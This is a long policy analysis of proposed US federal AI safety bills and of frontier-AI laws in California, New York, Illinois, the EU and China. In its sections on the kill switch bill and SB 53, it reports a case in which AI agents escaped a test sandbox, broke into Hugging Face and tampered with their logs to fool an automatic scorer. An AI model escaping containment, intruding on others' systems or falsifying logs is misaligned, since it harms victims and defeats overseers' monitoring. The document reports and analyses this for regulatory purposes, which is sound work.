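| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu, Nathaniel Moran) | Keep the ability to shut a model down; report incidents within 15 days | Computing worth more than $100 million and yearly revenue of at least $500 million from the technology | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million for defying an order | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 |
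| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Federal agencies and contractors build in safeguards for tracking and controlling agents | Buying or deploying AI agents | None announced | Introduced on 9 September 2026, according to its sponsors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Build no superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new agency has set rules | Abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks, or suffice to disempower humanity | The "corporate death penalty" for companies; up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Reportedly introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |

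Congressional records confirm the first three entries. The U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it, and congressional records give the same date for the kill switch bill. Accounts of the other two conflict. In mid-September, WLRN listed both as announced but not yet formally introduced, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 18 November, stated that Sanders and Casar had introduced the ban in September.

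#### Testing without a pass mark

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would bar a company from releasing a covered model unless it takes part in the tests and hands over what the Energy Department requests. A developer could still sell a model that did badly, so the bill falls short of licensing and is a long way from the senators' 2023 framework. However, the blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty for withholding information.

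The tests are mainly meant to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", so almost any fault might qualify. The department would need a narrower working definition to produce useful figures.

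#### Auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed enforcement. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and have an auditor check its compliance every year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, this organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

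The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge an order in court. The power over internal use matters because some of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The bill would also limit the White House, by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

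#### A switch for a known problem

Under the kill switch bill, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", even if nobody was hurt. It would be enough for a model to interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down or to hide its actions from a monitoring system. But the sponsor's copy of the bill counts these events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it was not a covered incident. The government could reply that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. The sponsors should settle the point, since they cite the break-in as a reason to pass the bill.

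A switch would not have shortened the attack either, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses that weakness more directly. It would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). But Common Dreams noted that the guidelines are voluntary, and a company that sells nothing to the government could ignore them. Some of the bill's backers also have products to sell. Infoblox, which provides domain-name services, praised the bill for promoting ways to find agents through the domain name system.

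#### Where superintelligence would begin

The scope of the proposed ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. This is a low bar, since the word usually means AI well beyond human ability. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the ban might cover a model already on sale. Crowell & Moring describes a different list of criteria that are easier to test for, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to stop it.

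The sponsors justify the pause by citing the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. The bill would take that decision away from the companies. It would set no deadline for ending the pause, which would last until a cabinet-level agency that does not yet exist had written its rules.

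### The talks on a "duty of care"

A separate Senate negotiation had the best chance of reaching a vote because two of the three senators leading it controlled the agenda, Thune, a South Dakota Republican, as majority leader and Sen. Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. They and Klobuchar were revising the bill that she and Thune had introduced in 2023. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear the following week.

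The main idea was a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, which doctors and carmakers already have. The senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This approach is attractive because Congress need not specify the steps, which would soon be out of date, but nobody has much experience of what is reasonable for a frontier developer. If all the leading companies monitor their agents poorly, each can point to the others as the normal standard.

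By 15 September Thune was calling the bill the "right approach" but publicly wondering whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, Sen. John Barrasso, saw no prospect of a vote. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch bill and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

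Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the senators had no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election, which he said frustrated him.

#### Attempts to skip the committee

Other senators sought to use unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a senator objects. Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek it on 16 September for a kill switch that companies would control. He thought anything broader "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

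Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a more demanding bill on 29 September. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

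Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he also wanted a federal law to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". His complaint about process was fair, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. His complaint about the Commerce Department was less consistent, because his own group had been discussing new powers for the commerce secretary.

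### The accord of 29 September

That same day Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives, several cabinet members and House Speaker Mike Johnson. He and six of the executives then signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the voluntary accord on AI safety. According to Roll Call, the accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It lists steps for doing so and adds that it may eventually make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

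The accord and the FRONTIER Act both rely on outside review. The act would require the largest developers to use an assessor licensed by the government, and a finding of imminent risk would go to an official who could suspend the model. A company that disliked its auditor's conclusions under the accord could reject them without breaking any law. Because the accord is a pledge, it also could not give the government the power to order shutdowns, as the kill switch bill would, or to require advance access, as Warner's bill would.

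When Trump was asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, thought the problem was their incentives. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Auditors can help with this if the company cannot easily dismiss them.

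The accord had an advantage over the bills in the table because it had been agreed, while none of them had become law. If companies carry it out, Congress will be able to see which kinds of review find real faults before making any of them compulsory.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Politicians and reporters have offered several explanations for the gap between warnings and laws. Some of these explanations can be tested because the two waves came under different presidents and at different points in the election cycle.

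#### The window and the calendar

One theory is that a shock briefly makes legislation possible. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points to the bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, including a gun safety law, a semiconductor law and $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending. Only the gun law fits the theory well. Congress passed it about a month after a school shooting in Texas, while the infrastructure and semiconductor laws took many months of ordinary bargaining.

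The timing in 2026 was bad. Coxon resigned in September, the House had only the week of 14 September to act before it left until after the election, and Johnson had no plans for a vote. This explains why nothing passed that month, but not the outcome of the 2023 wave, when the Senate had more than a year to act on what it heard in the forums. Congress returned in November 2026, and Schatz had urged members to use that session for AI, but it had not produced a law by early December.

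#### The president

Trump made his opposition plain, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill he might reject, and no reason to divide their party just before an election. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, even though the subject was prominent in the news.

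Trump's opposition makes agreement harder, but it cannot be the only obstacle, because Biden wanted legislation and Congress passed none for him either. Trump's opposition is also less absolute than his posts suggest. In 2025 he signed a law against intimate deepfakes, and in September 2026 he signed an accord that mentions future regulation.

#### China

Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its "edge to China", and Cruz described an economic and ideological race. This argument applies to the Sanders–Casar pause, at least until other countries agree to something similar. But it is probably not the main reason for Congress's inaction, because proposals that would hardly slow development also stalled, such as those for reporting an incident within 15 days or keeping a list of the agents on a federal network.

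#### Companies that want rules

Some opponents suspect that leading developers ask for regulation to burden their smaller competitors. The suspicion dates from Altman's 2023 proposal for licences, which could have made entering the market expensive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

The 2026 bills give this theory less support than licensing did. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue, and officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The kill switch bill exempts companies whose revenue from the technology is less than $500 million, though officials could redefine who is covered. The theory fits a general pause better, because a pause would freeze the market while the leading companies still had products to sell. Large companies clearly do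 stand to gain from a single national law in place of many state ones.

#### Scope and state law

Supporters of AI regulation disagree about who should be in charge of it. The five bills would give the work to the Energy Department, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NIST and a new agency. Trahan prefers Commerce because it would keep the work "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus", whereas Hawley and Blumenthal want classified testing. Each choice also suits a different set of congressional committees.

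They disagree more sharply about state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented this as replacing a patchwork of rules with a uniform standard. Roll Call reported that the bar would last three years, though Trahan's summary mentions no time limit. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the bill because it would restrict the states. Many Republicans, including Cruz, will not support a federal law without some restriction of this kind, but such restrictions are hard to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

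In November, a concession that pleased one side of this dispute put the bill's bipartisan sponsorship at risk. Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised. Her Republican co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Disagreement over what a law should contain is therefore the explanation that best fits both waves. The calendar and the president made it easier to leave that disagreement unresolved.

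### The case that restraint was right

Cruz, Johnson and Trump do not regard inaction as a failure. Their arguments, put together, run as follows.

1. Existing law already applies to AI companies. Trump wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"
2. Developers have good reasons to prevent accidents and know their systems better than officials do. Johnson said that they could slow down without the government telling them to.
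3. Rules written in a panic are likely to be bad ones, and hard to repeal. Cruz told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".
4. Mistaken rules would cost the United States more than a delay would, because China would gain on it.

The bills are good evidence for the third argument. The ban's summary might cover existing products, and the kill switch bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cite. Committees find such mistakes when they have time to look. A sceptic could add that the disasters people feared in 2023 had not happened by 2025, and that a licensing system built in 2023 might have protected the companies that were ahead at the time.

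Existing law is a weaker reply. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. If AI agents break in and no employee intended it, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Victims could still sue, but they might have to prove that the developer was careless, and the field has few settled standards for judging that. Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a law that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, which suggests that the two senators see a gap in existing law.

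Relying on the companies' own incentives also looks less safe after a summer in which OpenAI overlooked warnings inside its own systems. Sen. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax but wanted the industry to write its standards first and Congress to make some of them law later. That is a reasonable order for technical standards, but Congress can ask companies to report serious incidents before then. Without those reports, legislators will know less about whether self-regulation is working.

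The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against a ban or an open-ended pause and weakest against gathering information, which a careful legislator would want before deciding anything else.

### After the November elections

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. The bills of 2025 and 2026 will lapse in January.

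Voters cared about the subject. A September poll by AP and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, AP reported. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. That result is weaker evidence of concern about AI itself, because the question also covered data centres, which many people oppose over noise and electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres.

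Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December. Through a spokeswoman, he has promised an "ambitious AI agenda" and comprehensive legislation from January, but he has not specified what the legislation would require of developers. Hickenlooper had asked both candidates for leader to create a select committee on AI. Only Sen. Chris Van Hollen, who lost, supported a special committee. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a similar panel in the House.

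Individual members have made more specific proposals. Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report promptly if they lose control of an agent or a critical safeguard fails. Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for outside evaluation. Rep. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models that can improve themselves until other safeguards are in place, and would set criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, will enter the House with proposals for independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

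Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, told AP that he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He said it would be senseless to take the subject away from existing committees. If he still insists on overriding state laws, the Senate talks will resume roughly where they stopped, except that Democrats will control the committee.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for overlap with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. As AP summarised it, the White House wants Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill on those subjects. They do not include catastrophic risk, so Democrats would have to negotiate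 to add rules on it.

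## Laws already in force for frontier developers

While Congress debated, three US states and the European Union passed laws that require developers of frontier models to address catastrophic or systemic risk. China also has binding AI rules, but they deal mainly with other dangers.

| Law | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
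| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
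| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | 72 hours | Independent auditors; attorney general | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
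| China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Promptly, for illegal content or use | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | No fine of their own; up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

### California: publish a plan and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these.

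When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this summary in the model's system card, which it would probably have written anyway. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

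Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office and are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a smaller share for bigger companies. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

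The act also protects employees who manage these risks if they report a concern to the attorney general or a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the $10,000 penalty for violating those protections "meagre".

#### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that requirement. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

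On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for independent audits of AI. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. An auditor may accept the market rate from the company it examines, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

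Neither law fills the gap that legislators left in SB 53. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit. It does offer a small incentive to get one, because a developer sued over harm from its model can cite an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

### New York and Illinois: faster reports and compulsory audits

New York's RAISE Act copies most of the structure of California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that the act also differs by creating an office with the power to write rules. That office could add detail to developers' duties without waiting for the legislature.

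New York's March 2026 rewrite of the RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also has no audit requirement or whistleblower protection.

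Illinois went further than California and New York. Its law will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, an obligation that the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to the software company Airia (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

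The audit duty starts in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The duty to publish a safety plan also starts then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which makes sense because auditors need a plan to check. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the law also sets rules on what auditors can see, how long records must be kept and how much of the audit result is made public.

### The European Union: reduce the risk as well as describe it

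The EU's AI Act covers more developers than the American laws because its computing threshold is ten times lower. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing one.

Under Article 55, the developer's main duties are to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The duty to mitigate distinguishes this law from California's, which requires a developer to describe how it reduces risks and then do what it described. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

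The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out procedures for meeting the AI Act's briefly worded duties. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. They agree to use outside evaluators in most cases, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They must always assess certain risks, including CBRN attacks and loss of control.

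Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and find its own way to show the Commission that it does.

### China: binding rules on content, advice on catastrophe

China's Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that can influence public opinion. In practice, this works much like a licence. The measures forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism and violence. If a provider finds people using its service for illegal activity, it must restrict or suspend their access, keep records and report to the authorities.

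Binding Chinese rules would therefore cover a user who asked a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, but the measures do not require developers to test whether their models can provide such help. The measures also do not cover loss of control, and they exempt models that companies do not offer to the public in China. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks more closely but gives developers no specific duty on weapons or loss of control.

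Both dangers appear in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is advisory and contains China's clearest statements about mass harm. Of the five regimes, China has the earliest compulsory check on public AI services.

### Disclosure, audit and a duty not to release

A government can make a developer disclose its safety plan, submit to an outside audit, or keep a dangerous model off the market. The American laws mostly require disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts documents that developers create themselves with the independent verification that Illinois is adding.

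None of the three state laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the rewritten law drops the ban. If a developer promises in its published plan not to release a model above a certain level of danger, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. However, the developer writes the plan itself and can later remove the promise.

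The EU comes closest to imposing a duty not to release a model. A developer that cannot reduce a systemic risk to an acceptable level would struggle to claim that it had mitigated the risk, and signatories of the code promise not to proceed in that case. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. China can keep an unregistered service from the public, but mainly because of its content.

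### A worked example: a dangerous test result

Suppose a large American developer tests an unreleased model in 2028 and finds that it gives beginners substantial help in making a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt, the model has not deceived anyone, and the company wants to release it worldwide, including in China.

| Law | Who must be told, and when | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
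| California | The public, on the day of release; possibly the Office of Emergency Services, in the next quarterly summary | Only the developer, though the attorney general can seek a penalty if the release breaks its own plan |
| New York | As in California, with the new state office receiving any summary | As in California |
| Illinois | As in California; an auditor may see the result at the next annual audit | As in California |
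| EU | The AI Office, normally by the time of release in Europe, if the developer signed the code | The Commission, within the EU |
| China | Nobody during internal testing; regulators assess the service before launch | Regulators, by refusing registration |

A bad test result does not trigger the short American deadlines because it is not a critical safety incident, which requires either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. The company might not have to include the result in its quarterly summary either, since the summary covers risk "resulting from internal use" and the company could say that the danger comes from customers. If it shelves the model, it may never have to tell anyone outside the company.

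If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of the result, but it may black out details to protect public safety. Its own plan is the main constraint. If the plan requires strong filters at this level of danger, releasing the model without them is a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million in California. The company could weaken the plan first and would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so customers could be using the model before anyone outside the company reads the justification.

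Even if the emergency office heard in time, it could do little. The Institute for Law & AI found that the office "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior", and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

In the EU, the developer first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office disagrees, it can ask for the evidence, test the model and require changes. An order to withdraw the model would apply only in the EU, so the developer could still sell it in the United States. The order would also probably come after release, because the AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a model beforehand.

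Chinese regulators see a service before the public does, but the measures direct their attention to other matters, so they might miss this danger unless they look for it.

### Did an exemption for tests let OpenAI off?

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). One explanation is that the law exempts tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

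The statute does not support this. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the one involving models that deceive their developer has an exception for evaluations. The exception applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its exercise to measure how well models attack software, so the exception arguably does not apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach the same view in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

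The other three kinds of incident require actual harm. The break-in injured nobody, and the damage it did was far from catastrophic. If an agent had escaped from the same test and killed someone, the developer would have had to report it.

That leaves the deception clause. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that the agents had tampered with their logs, which strengthens the case for a report, although the tampering was aimed mostly at the automatic scorer. The harder condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because limited damage to one company is far less severe than mass casualties.

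A fair reply is that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just done that. The clause also concerns what an incident shows about future risk, not how much it cost. Snow's reading is defensible, but a lawyer could credibly argue the opposite, and developers will file few reports under a duty this open to dispute.

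The legislature deliberately created much of this gap. Late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in. The bill's text partly supports him, since its list of incidents included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls. But these counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

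OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stricter law. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would address OpenAI's slowness to notice what its own agents were doing, but even a developer that monitored well might not be obliged to report anything it found.

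Arnold and Llerena would change what triggers a report. They want developers to report, before anyone is harmed, whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, failed safeguards or advanced ability in biology and hacking. That rule would have covered the break-in and would also cover the biological test result in the worked example.

### Enforcement so far

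The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows that whether a developer has complied can depend heavily on wording the developer chose. It also shows that published frameworks can work as intended, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it released.

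Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Regardless of how the dispute over incident reports is resolved, SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its own plan, including the parts on internal use. Bonta could therefore ask whether the company did so when its staff saw warning signs in May. An investigation is only an early step toward a penalty, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027.

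The European Commission gained its full powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Requests for information are the natural place to start, because the Commission's AI Office needs to know what a developer found before it can decide whether to test the model. A false or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine. Outsiders may hear little about the early requests because Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information.

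A fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover is a much larger threat than the American penalties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, 600 times the most California can seek for one violation.

China's regulators have the longest record. They have registered several hundred generative AI services since 2023, so companies there are used to asking permission before they launch. We can infer little from this about how the regulators would handle a model with dangerous capabilities in biology.

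### Cost, patchwork and weakness

The California Senate Appropriations Committee estimated in its *AB 1405* (2025) analysis that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The compliance burden on developers is limited because most duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

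Reporting rules can also discourage companies from assessing risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that must report the results of its risk assessments, but faces no minimum standard for doing them, has a reason to do fewer or to do them badly. In the worked example, the developer would have had less to disclose if it had never run the biology test. Minimum testing requirements would help, though they would raise costs.

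The complaint that developers now face different rules in every state is harder to judge. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) stresses that all three states use the same core template. Both descriptions are accurate, but a patchwork is expensive mainly when its rules conflict, and these do not. A developer meets the strictest version of the reporting and audit duties in all three states if it reports incidents within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger and within 72 hours otherwise, and passes the Illinois audit. New York's new office could make the laws diverge by writing its own rules.

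California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. No such federal rule exists yet, but President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that tried to discourage state AI laws. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing as well.

Some critics think the laws are too weak to be worth copying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". It objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two California cases so far fit this description, since one began with a watchdog and the other with the victim's own disclosure.

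*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a first step. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong remedy, but waiting leaves people exposed. The report therefore proposes making developers produce evidence and letting governments check it, so that later laws can be based on better evidence. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office, which gives them both expertise and a stake in how the law works.

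This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, provided that disclosure yields the evidence. The public learned of the most informative incident of 2026 through the victim, a voluntary statement and investigators whom OpenAI had invited. The report accepts that California must ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. Audits will help with that less than their supporters hope, because an auditor who checks a company against its own plan can certify that the company followed it without assessing whether the model was safe to release.
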